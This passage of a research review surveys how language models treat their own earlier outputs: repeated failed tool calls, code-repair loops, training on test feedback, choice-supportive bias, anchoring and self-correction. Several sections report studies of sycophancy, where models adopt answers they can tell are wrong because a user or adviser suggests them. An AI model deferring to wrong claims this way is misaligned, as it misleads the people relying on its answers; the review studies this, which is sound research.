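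Every model became more likely to write the failed call again. The odds of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8 on average. Among four candidate calls, one correct, the failed call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The text of the call accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message also raised the probability slightly, perhaps because it named the same tool and argument.

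In a second test, three of the models had to repair Python programs using real error messages from the interpreter. Here the messages did make the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program, but the program's own text made them more likely to repeat it, and this effect was far larger. The models therefore used some of the information that the program was wrong, but its effect was too weak to counteract the copying.

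Gumaan created these failures by introducing errors into correct calls and programs, so that every model faced the same ones. The starting probability of 0.06 is low partly because the models would seldom have made those mistakes themselves. A call that a model had just chosen would start at a much higher probability.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls did not measurably change the probability. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the error removed 76% of the increase. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from removing the failed call.

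Gumaan then let the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model make its own mistakes in 24 office tasks. With the failed calls left in the conversation, 31% of its failed actions were exact repeats of earlier failures. When the software deleted each failed call, which amounts to starting again, the figure rose to 80%. The model always chose the most probable token, so its new attempts were not random draws, and the result therefore doesn't contradict Verma.

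Less repetition didn't lead to more success in these tasks. Software that blocked the model from writing any failed call again cut repeats from 31% to 8%, but the model solved 42% of the tasks with or without it. In one case, the model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The instruction not to repeat calls raised success to 58% without clearly reducing repetition. The reason is unclear because the test covered only 24 tasks and one very small model.

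### Which errors models repair

Some kinds of error are much easier to repair than others. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, tested models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on HumanEval and MBPP, the benchmark from which MBPP+ derives. Llama 3.2 3B solved 46.7% of the HumanEval problems in one attempt and 57.3% with up to three repairs. On MBPP, its score rose from 59.9% to 67.0%.

On HumanEval, the models repaired 50% to 67% of the programs that used an undefined name, depending on the configuration, but 4% to 24% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. McAndrews explains that the error message for an undefined name identifies the name and the line, while a failed test shows only a symptom, such as a result of 3 where the test expected 5. Similarly, Parab and colleagues found that in rule induction, refinement mostly fixed errors in the code and seldom corrected a wrong hypothesis.

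The study didn't compare repair with resampling, so it doesn't show that the error messages produced the gains. An undefined name is often a slip that a fresh attempt would avoid. On two HumanEval problems, however, every model kept inventing the same wrong name even though the error message identified it. A strong prior from training would explain this better than anchoring on one attempt, since different models made the same mistake.

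Repair can also break working code. When McAndrews let the loop continue after a program had passed its tests, Llama broke 33 of the 76 programs it had got right the first time, and a Qwen coding model broke 19 of 132. Much of the benefit of tests in such a loop is that they show when to stop.

Larger models repair more of their errors. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to four repairs per problem. Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP. The models repaired about 77% of undefined-name errors and about 45% of wrong answers, so logic errors were still harder to repair, but models could now fix a substantial share of them.

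Arimbur also compared repair with fresh attempts. Fresh attempts did about three points better for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, but for stronger models repair matched or beat them and used fewer tokens. This fits the shrinking penalty in Verma's results, and the gains Yen and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.7 extend the trend.

Some of the measured improvement may not come from debugging. The same tests supplied the feedback and the final score, so an error message could reveal an answer that the model needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain of 17.1 points on HumanEval, the largest on that benchmark, also arose partly because its reasoning text sometimes prevented the software from extracting the code from its first answer.

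### Training models to use test results

Models can also learn to use feedback through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 3.1 models on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. The model has three attempts at each problem, and after a failed attempt it sees the results of a few public tests. The final reward is 1 if the last program passes every test, including hidden ones, and −1 if it fails any, with 0.2 deducted for each reply that contains no valid code. Because of the hidden tests, the model can't earn the reward just by copying expected answers from the feedback.

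The table shows the percentage of test problems solved with a budget of three programs, which are either independent attempts or successive attempts with feedback.

| Model | Independent attempts | Attempts with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |

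Before training, feedback made little difference or slightly lowered the score, even for GPT-4o. The untrained Llama models made very small edits and often returned the same program despite feedback that pointed out the error. After training, they made larger changes, and feedback raised the 8B model's score by 6.3 points and the 70B model's by 9.8. The 8B model got slightly worse at independent attempts, so its improvement came entirely from what it did after a failure.

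Larger edits could help just by adding variety, even if the models ignored the feedback. Gehring and colleagues tested this by giving the trained models random feedback, taken from a wrong solution to an unrelated problem, while still stopping the loop when a program passed the public tests. The models repaired far fewer errors. The chance that a single run solved the problem also fell, and it fell further when more attempts were allowed, but the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeded fell only slightly. The training had therefore taught the models both to use feedback and to vary their attempts, and with enough runs this variety could nearly make up for useless feedback.

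The training method also mattered. Fine-tuning on conversations that had ended in a correct program didn't improve results on the test problems. Reinforcement learning on single attempts raised the 70B model's score with feedback from 27.5% to 32.9%, while training with feedback raised it to 40.1%. The 8B model barely benefited from single-attempt training. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on writing programs made a model better at writing them but not at repairing them, and often made its repairs worse.

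Training for repair helped less when the model could generate many programs. With 100 programs per problem and ten final submissions, the 70B model improved only from 50.3% to 54.5%. Gehring and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made its outputs less varied, and that variety matters more when a model has many attempts.

A later method, *MURPHY* (2025), changes how failed attempts earn credit during training. The model writes several repairs of each failed program, which form a tree. In one version, the credit for a program v is

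credit(v) = max(own score of v, highest credit among its repairs).

*MURPHY* gives a program full credit in training if one of its repairs passes all the tests, even if the program itself passes only a fifth of them and would normally score 0.2. This favours first attempts that the model can go on to fix, but it doesn't distinguish between repairs guided by the feedback and lucky ones. Models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters scored up to 6 points higher when trained this way than with the best earlier method of training on test feedback.

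Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, extended this kind of training to cases where running the code is impractical. They trained CWM, an open-weight coding model, to predict what a program will output and to repair programs using real test results. It then solved new problems using its own predictions in place of the real results. On CodeContests it solved 63.2% of problems this way, compared with 65.3% with real results and 60.8% for a version trained to answer in one attempt. Without the training, repairing code from predicted results lowered CWM's score by 4.8 points and Qwen3-32B's by 10.6. The untrained models often predicted the outputs wrongly and ignored the feedback.

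Even the trained model seems to stay too close to its first program. When it could write up to ten versions of a program, it scored lower than when it wrote ten independent programs and used its predictions to pick one. Maimon and colleagues suspect that it keeps fixing one solution when it should explore others. However, the model stopped after 3.3 versions on average, so it wrote fewer programs when revising, and some of the difference may come from submitting a wrong program too early.

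## Showing or hiding a model's first answer

A question with two possible answers gives a cleaner measure of how strongly a model holds to its own work than a programming task does, because a failed program may be mostly right. The model's first answer to such a question is a single letter, and seeing it again gives the model no information it couldn't work out from the question. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used two-answer questions to measure how a model responds to its own earlier answer and to advice.

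Most of their questions were about the latitudes of cities, for example whether that of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After the model had answered, it received a second prompt and made a final choice. The researchers varied three parts of the second prompt:

- The model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place.
- The prompt described another language model, the adviser, whose answer agreed with the first answer, contradicted it, or appeared as "xx".
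- The prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%.

These make 36 combinations, and the researchers tested Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, on 2,000 questions in each. They invented the adviser and chose its answer and stated accuracy to suit each condition.

They read the model's confidence from its output probabilities. Before a model writes "a" or "b", it computes a score for each, x_a and x_b. Its confidence in a is

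exp(x_a/τ) / [exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ)],

where a larger τ makes the model look less sure. They set τ to 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B because that value made confidence match accuracy most closely on 40,000 other questions. Answers with a confidence of 0.8 should then be right about 80% of the time.

This method leaves no record in the conversation, whereas a person who has given a confidence rating remembers it. Asking the model how sure it is might also measure its readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found this pattern in the confidence that models report in words.

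### The effect of seeing the answer

Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the model received contrary advice, it changed hidden answers in 85.0% of cases and visible ones in 39.2%. It never changed a visible answer without contrary advice.

Keeping an answer is not a mistake when the model has received no new information, and some of the changes made when the first answer is hidden are due to chance. A model that gives one answer with probability 0.9 will give different answers in 18% of pairs of independent draws. The rates of change therefore don't show by themselves that the model held to its first answer too strongly.

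The confidence scores are better evidence. When the model received no advice, its average confidence in its first choice stayed almost exactly the same if the answer was hidden, but was 0.21 too high if the answer was visible. Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option more after choosing it. In one experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, people judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the choice they had just made, as though they had stopped considering the alternatives.

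### Comparison with an ideal observer

To find out how far advice should move the model, the researchers compared it with an observer who follows Bayes' rule. Let p be the initial confidence in the first answer and r the adviser's stated accuracy. If the adviser picks the other answer, the new confidence in the first answer should be

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r].

Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.8 and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The chance that the model is right and the adviser wrong is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The chance that the model is wrong and the adviser right is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The new confidence should be 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63, so the model should become less sure but keep its answer.

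When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, it changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have if the advice disagreed with that answer, but only 1.10 times as much if the advice agreed. In the example, the larger change would lower its confidence from 0.80 to 0.37 and reverse its answer.

By the formula, the model should switch to a contrary adviser's answer only if the adviser's accuracy, r, is greater than the model's confidence, p. The switching point should be a confidence of 0.50 for an adviser with 50% accuracy, 0.60 for one with 60% and 0.70 for one with 70%. With its answer hidden, Gemma's switching points were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96. An adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-choice question is guessing, and the prompt included this fact, but Gemma still followed the adviser more than half the time at confidences below 0.77.

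Three other models showed a similar pattern. The table gives the percentage of answers each model changed after contrary advice and, as a multiple of the ideal change, how far its confidence moved when its first answer was hidden.

| Model | Changed, answer visible | Changed, answer hidden | Multiple of ideal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 3.40 |
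| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | not available |

OpenAI did not give access to o1-preview's output probabilities, so the researchers could analyze only its choices. A fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from DeepSeek, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). The researchers concluded that the model couldn't follow the advice and left it out of the rest of the analysis.

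GPT-4o is the clearest example of a model that is both stubborn and too deferential. Without advice, it changed its first answer 35.2% of the time when that answer was hidden from it, but only 0.7% of the time when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed with a visible answer, GPT-4o changed it 83.8% of the time.

In the Gemma models, overreaction to contrary advice and stubbornness about a visible first answer partly cancelled out. After contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B's confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low with the answer hidden and 0.09 too high with it visible. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 0.34 too low and 0.01 too high. Hiding the first answer is therefore not a simple remedy for stubbornness, because it also removes a check on overreaction to advice. These averages can mask large errors in opposite directions on individual questions.

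### Why contrary advice counts for too much

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the overreaction to a special sensitivity to contradiction, perhaps a result of training models to satisfy people. Another study suggests a different mechanism. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) measured how much of a model's initial preference survives when it receives an answer from outside. Their formula works with log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an answer divided by the probability of its rival:

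final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the outside answer.

An ideal observer has w = 1 because new evidence is no reason to discount what it already knew. In arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65 for the nine models measured.

Discounting the prior in this way can produce the lopsided result. Suppose a model with a confidence of 0.8 has w = 0.65 and gives an adviser with 70% accuracy 1.6 times the weight it deserves, a figure chosen here to fit Gemma's results. Contrary advice then lowers its confidence to 0.39 instead of the correct 0.63, while supporting advice raises it to 0.91 instead of 0.90. The model overreacts to contradiction and responds almost perfectly to agreement, even though it gives both kinds of advice the same weight. Kumaran and colleagues' results may therefore not require any special sensitivity to contradiction.

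A model can adopt a suggested answer even when it is able to recognise that the answer is wrong. On logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it, then adopted the same answer 93% to 100% of the time when solving the problem.

### What the control experiments rule out

A model could keep its visible answer by copying the letter without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the planted wrong answer in 74.5% of cases but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was still using the question.

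This rules out blind copying, but the visible letter could still have a weaker influence on the model's answer. The model kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time on a task it could do perfectly, although the advice may have contributed. The letter's influence could be stronger on questions where the model is unsure, such as those about latitudes.

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), replacing a model's earlier answer with another sample of its usual answer changed almost nothing. When the replacement was an answer the model seldom gives, nine of ten models were much more likely to return to their usual answer, almost regardless of what the next message contained. When a model drops an unlikely planted answer, this may therefore show how strongly it favours its usual answer, but little about how it responds to pressure.

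The model still favors a first answer it can see when the relevant facts are also in the prompt, so most of this bias can't be explained by prompt text outweighing facts recalled from training. Kumaran and colleagues invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. The model changed its first answer in 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden. The greater weight of prompt text might still explain some of the bias, because the main text reports no significant difference in size from the original experiment, while a figure caption describes the bias as significantly smaller.

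In the remaining control, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The researchers conclude that Gemma favours an answer because the answer is its own. However, the new prompt added that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which might have made its answer seem less trustworthy.

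Two studies with different methods support the idea that models hold to an answer partly because it is their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own reply and in the user's message. Every model was significantly more confident in what looked like its own reply. The paper's explanation is that a model treats having written an answer as a sign that it must have had good reason to.

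In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas with answers on a seven-point scale. They showed each model a position it had not chosen and described it as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. The models were generally more influenced by a position when it was presented as their own.

The importance of ownership seems to conflict with the experiments on code, where seeing the text of a failed attempt led small models to repeat it even after an error message. But models could both copy earlier text and favor their own answers, and these tendencies could contribute differently in the two settings, since a program has many tokens to copy and a latitude answer has only one that matters.

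### Evidence from newer models

Kumaran and colleagues tested models that are now old. GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024, and Gemma 3 from early 2025. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the study in 2026, but nobody seems to have rerun the whole experiment on models released that year. The earlier *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) suggested that the bias depends heavily on the prompt's wording and may be weaker in larger models.

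Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) is the closest test of advice-taking on 2026 models. They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the prompt gave the claim's source a better record of accuracy. This also happened when a model had already committed to the correct answer.

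Models from the same company differed widely in how often they adopted suggestions. On a set of questions where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. The rates rose to 27% and 98% when the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as trustworthy. Opus 5 was harder to mislead, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted. The study did not hide the models' answers or compute the ideal change in confidence, so it can't show whether either model still overreacts the way Gemma did.

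Shapira and colleagues also found a link between the two kinds of openness inside two smaller open-weight models. Out of billions of weights, they set to zero 1,000 that supported agreement with mistaken users. The models then agreed with such users less often but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their other abilities remained largely intact. A method that makes a model less deferential may also make it worse at correcting its errors.

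*Silent Dissent* (2026) compared visible and hidden answers in agents that had given in to a majority. The researchers measured how clearly an agent's internal state still contained a fact behind its original answer. Hiding that answer lowered the measure by 0.44 for Qwen3.5-4B but raised it by 0.23 for a Llama model. This exploratory analysis suggests that showing a model its own answer can have opposite effects in different models.

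An answer can also influence a model's replies to other questions. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, asked 22 open-weight models pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. Armstrong fixed the model's first answer as "yes" or "no" and measured

log-odds of a second "yes" after "yes" − log-odds of a second "yes" after "no".

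The two conversations differed in only one token, so any difference in the second reply had to come from that token. For each model, Armstrong found a single pattern in the internal activity that carried most of the token's influence. Removing this pattern left at most 17% of the effect, while removing a random pattern left most of it.

Some first answers instead made the same answer to the next question less likely, and in one Qwen model, changing only the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) reversed how the model used the pattern. The models had up to 72 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Since the first answer always appeared as the model's own, the experiment doesn't show whether someone else's answer would have had the same effect.

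### Numbers that the model did not produce

In classic anchoring experiments like Tversky and Kahneman's, the number that influences people comes from outside. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this form of anchoring in seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. The models read management scenarios and chose an answer on a numbered scale. Each scenario had a control version and a version with an irrelevant number added, and each model answered both ten times under each setting. The anchoring score was

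(average answer with the anchor − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1),

with the sign set so that a positive score means a move towards the anchor.

The average score was 0.163, or about 1.6 steps on an eleven-point scale. It was positive in all seven models, ranging from 0.11 for Qwen3 with reasoning to 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. The effect is very large relative to how much the scores varied (a standardised size of 1.89), but it comes from only five scenarios.

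More reasoning did not reduce anchoring. Kraishan requested limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, but the models used far fewer on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 never averaged more than 620, GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged between about 1,300 and 1,600. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that reason at much greater length.

Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, by an average of 0.015. This reduction was less than a tenth of the anchoring effect and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The instruction did not warn the models that the anchor number was irrelevant, so an explicit warning might work better or worse. Another possible remedy is to ask for several estimates instead of one, but *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias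 Language Model Judgments* (2026) found that this does not reliably remove biases.

Kraishan also tested escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a course of action because of an earlier investment in it. All seven models leaned slightly the other way, with an average score of −0.07, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Reading about an earlier commitment in a scenario evidently doesn't affect a model the way seeing its own answer does.

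The size of an anchoring effect can depend on how researchers test for it. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeats the question about African countries in the United Nations but excludes it from the overall results, because models may have read about the original experiment in training. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) creates 2,430 versions of one anchoring experiment by varying the model, the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt introduces it, the question and the treatment of outliers. It uses these versions to show that such choices can lead to different conclusions.

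A difference in measurement might also explain why an irrelevant number influenced all the models Kraishan tested, while another model's answer had no clear effect on Gemma's choices. A weak influence can shift an estimate by a step or two on a scale, but it changes a choice between two options only when the model is nearly undecided.

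## Asking a model to correct itself without new information

When Gemma 3 12B could see its first answer, it never changed that answer unless an adviser disagreed, but nobody had asked it to look for mistakes. Many systems show a model its answer again and tell it to review and improve it, without adding a test result, advice or any other sign of whether the answer is right. An ideal reasoner would gain nothing from this, but a language model might, because the review gives it more computation and because checking an answer can be easier than finding one.

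### Early gains and where they came from

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an answer, comments on it, and rewrites it given all the earlier versions and comments, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. Several of these tasks were about quality, such as making a conversational reply more engaging. On that task, GPT-4's revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons with its first ones.

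On school mathematics problems, the gain from self-correction was between 0 and 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT wrote that everything looked good in its own solution. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain was over 5 points, so the main obstacle was detecting the errors.

Some of the other gains came from better instructions. In one task the model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts, and self-correction raised ChatGPT's coverage of them from 44% to 67%. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all the concepts, while the feedback step checked for missing ones. When the researchers added that requirement to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% in one attempt, and self-correction then lowered this to 75.1%.

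In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had models write a short reflection after each failure and included it in the prompt for the next attempt. They reported a gain of 20 points on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. But between attempts, software compared each answer with the correct one, and the model retried only the questions it had got wrong. The model therefore received binary feedback, so the gain doesn't show that it can correct itself without new information. The reflections did seem to help, since retries without them solved none of the failed questions.

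Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without access to the correct answers. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. When the correct answers were available, the process stopped as soon as the model was right. Otherwise, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

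| Model and benchmark | First answer | Loop stops when right | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (mathematics) | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Even in the third column, random guessing could account for most of the gain on CommonSenseQA. The questions have five options, so a program that picked at random among the remaining options whenever GPT-3.5 was wrong would fix half of its errors in two rounds and reach 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

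The wording of the request explains part of the drop in accuracy. The prompt for GPT-3.5 told it to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. With three other prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0% after one round. The smallest of these drops is a single question. Llama 2's accuracy fell further, from 62.0% to 58.0% after one round with the mildest prompt and to 41.5% after two.

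### When a second look pays

Let a be the share of questions that the model gets right at first, b the share of those right answers that it spoils, and c the share of its wrong answers that it fixes. Its accuracy after the review is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose that a model starts at 70%, spoils 8% of its right answers and fixes 15% of its wrong ones. Its new accuracy is 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.644 + 0.045 = 0.689. The model fixes errors at almost twice the rate at which it spoils right answers, yet it ends up slightly worse, because it has more right answers to spoil. To break even, b would have to be

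(1 − a)c / a = 0.045 / 0.70,

or about 0.064. For a model that starts at 95% with the same c, the limit is about 0.008, or one right answer in 127.

Rearranging the formula shows that a review helps only if a is less than c/(b + c), which is 0.65 in the example. If b and c stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach this value from any starting point. In practice the rates change, because the errors that remain after a round tend to be harder to fix.

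If the loop stops once the answer is right, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so accuracy can't fall. Without that protection, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in the first round, so it must have changed at least 49% of its right answers to wrong ones. Stopping when a program passes its tests protects working code in the same way. McAndrews found that models broke many correct programs when the repair loop continued after the programs had passed.

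### Choosing an option or writing an answer

The two rates depend on the form of the answer. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six small and mid-sized models the same questions as multiple choice and as free text, followed by five rounds of review. One set asked who a pronoun refers to, and the other was about common misconceptions.

On multiple-choice questions, the models seldom changed their answers, so they kept most of their right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. Rahmani and colleagues call this "logit inertia", meaning that a new round of reasoning seldom raises the probability of an initially unlikely option enough for the model to choose it. Kumaran and colleagues found something similar when a model could see its first choice. The models changed free-text answers more often. Early changes tended to be corrections, but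 in later rounds the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones as they drifted away from the question.

One question falsely assumed that all Mexicans belong to the same church. Llama 3.1 8B first wrote that they belong to the Roman Catholic Church, then withdrew this answer in its first review. In the multiple-choice version, the model moved from one wrong option to another and reached the right one only in the fifth round.

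The accuracy figures show a weaker pattern. The table averages the scores of the six models with the plain prompt, in percent.

| Questions and format | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free text | 21.3 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 21.7 |
| Pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Misconceptions, free text | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 61.9 |

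The pronoun questions were the only set where free-text scores rose early and then fell, by about two points each way. The largest gain was in multiple choice, where the models rarely overturned wrong answers. This is possible under the formula because a model that changes almost no right answers to wrong ones needs only a few corrections to raise its score. Each set has only about a hundred questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

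### Which methods and models gain

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares many correction methods in a benchmark called CorrectBench. Some use only the model, while others let it consult a search engine or other tools. The table shows the average percent accuracy of several models with a plain prompt, a prompt to reason step by step, and four correction methods. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and MATH contains competition math problems. Chain-of-Verification has the model write and answer questions that check its draft.

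| Method | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 18.6 | 86.5 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16.5 | 92.0 | 72.6 | 78.0 |
| Self-Refine | 40.7 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 37.4 | 92.2 | 79.3 | 78.5 |
| Reflexion without tools | 19.3 | 67.6 | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| Reflexion with tools | 26.9 | 89.9 | 81.4 | 82.2 |

These results are more favourable than Huang and colleagues', but they can depend heavily on outside help. Reflexion beat the plain prompt on all four benchmarks when it had tools, but lost 10 to 19 points on three of them without tools. On GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning in a single answer did as well as the best correction methods.

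Some of the large gain on GPQA may come from recovering answers that the models could have given but that the plain prompt or the grading lost. The baseline of 18.6% suggests there were many such answers, because GPQA questions normally have four options and random guesses would score 25%.

Tie and colleagues also measured b and c directly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Chain-of-Verification, the model corrected 31.6% of its wrong answers on GPQA and changed 8.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Both rates were better on HotPotQA, at 52.1% and 6.7%. But the model's initial accuracy was 32.3% on GPQA and 88.3% on HotPotQA, so it had far fewer wrong answers to correct on HotPotQA. The formula therefore gives a gain of about 19 points on GPQA and 0.2 points on HotPotQA.

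High initial accuracy may also explain why DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues classify as a reasoning model, hardly improved with any of the methods. They suggest that reasoning models already check their work while producing the first answer. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, started with lower accuracy and improved on most benchmarks.

Correction generally took longer than a plain prompt. On a sample of MATH problems, the plain prompt used 791 tokens on average and scored 68.5%, while Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 and scored 75.0%. RARR, which looks up evidence with a search engine, used 533 tokens and scored 76.3%. Combining methods raised accuracy further but took more time. Tie and colleagues didn't compare these methods with using the same number of tokens to generate several fresh answers.

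### Revising many attempts and then voting

Without a checker to pick out a correct answer, the usual way to use several fresh attempts is self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer. Huang and colleagues found that self-consistency scored 88.2% on GSM8K with GPT-3.5, compared with 83.0% for a debate between copies of the model, using nine responses each.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Refining Over Resampling*, who combined revision with voting. Their method works as follows:

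1. The model writes eight independent solutions.
2. For each solution, it continues or rewrites the reasoning, criticises the result, and writes a corrected version.
3. It repeats step 2 for four rounds.
4. The most common of the eight final answers wins.

They tested four open-weight models on five mathematics benchmarks. The table shows percentages for their method and for a vote over eight unrevised solutions. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

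| Model | Average, vote only | Average, revise and vote | MATH500, vote only | MATH500, revise and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0 | 44.6 | 79.0 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 58.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0 | 29.5 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5 | 24.9 | 49.8 | 56.2 |

Both methods start from eight solutions, but revision uses more computation than the vote. Generating the solutions takes eight model calls, and revising them for four rounds takes another 96. If generating eight solutions takes eight times as much computation as generating one, the published figures imply that revision used about six times as much computation as the vote for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and over thirty times as much for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not scale up the vote to match. The study lacks a control that votes over about a hundred fresh solutions.

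They give two reasons to expect little from more samples. One is that new solutions mostly repeat a few lines of reasoning. On one benchmark, the average number of distinct approaches rose only from about 1.2 with two samples to 2.5 with 32. The other is that random slips affect every sample. Suppose that the answer a model is heading for is right with probability λ, and that a slip with probability h replaces it with one of the k − 1 other possible answers. A single attempt is then right with probability

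λ(1 − h) + (1 − λ)h/(k − 1).

With λ = 0.7, h = 0.2 and k = 5, accuracy is 0.575, well below 0.7. But if the slips are independent, a vote over several samples can remove them without any revision. With eight samples, each with an 80% chance of avoiding a slip, the most common answer is almost always the one the model would give without slips, and accuracy returns to nearly 0.7. Revision can therefore beat a large enough vote only if it fixes errors more systematic than random slips.

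Criticism seems to account for little of the gain. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4% with the vote alone, 55.6% with the method minus its criticism step, and 58.0% with the full method. Much of the benefit may come from giving a weak model more chances to work through or finish its solutions.

Revisions often made right answers wrong, and for some models and rounds they spoiled more answers than they fixed. Voting can hide this, and the voted answer can even improve when no individual solution does. Suppose three of eight solutions are right and the other five share the same wrong answer. If revision changes three of those five to three different wrong answers, the right answer wins by three votes to two.

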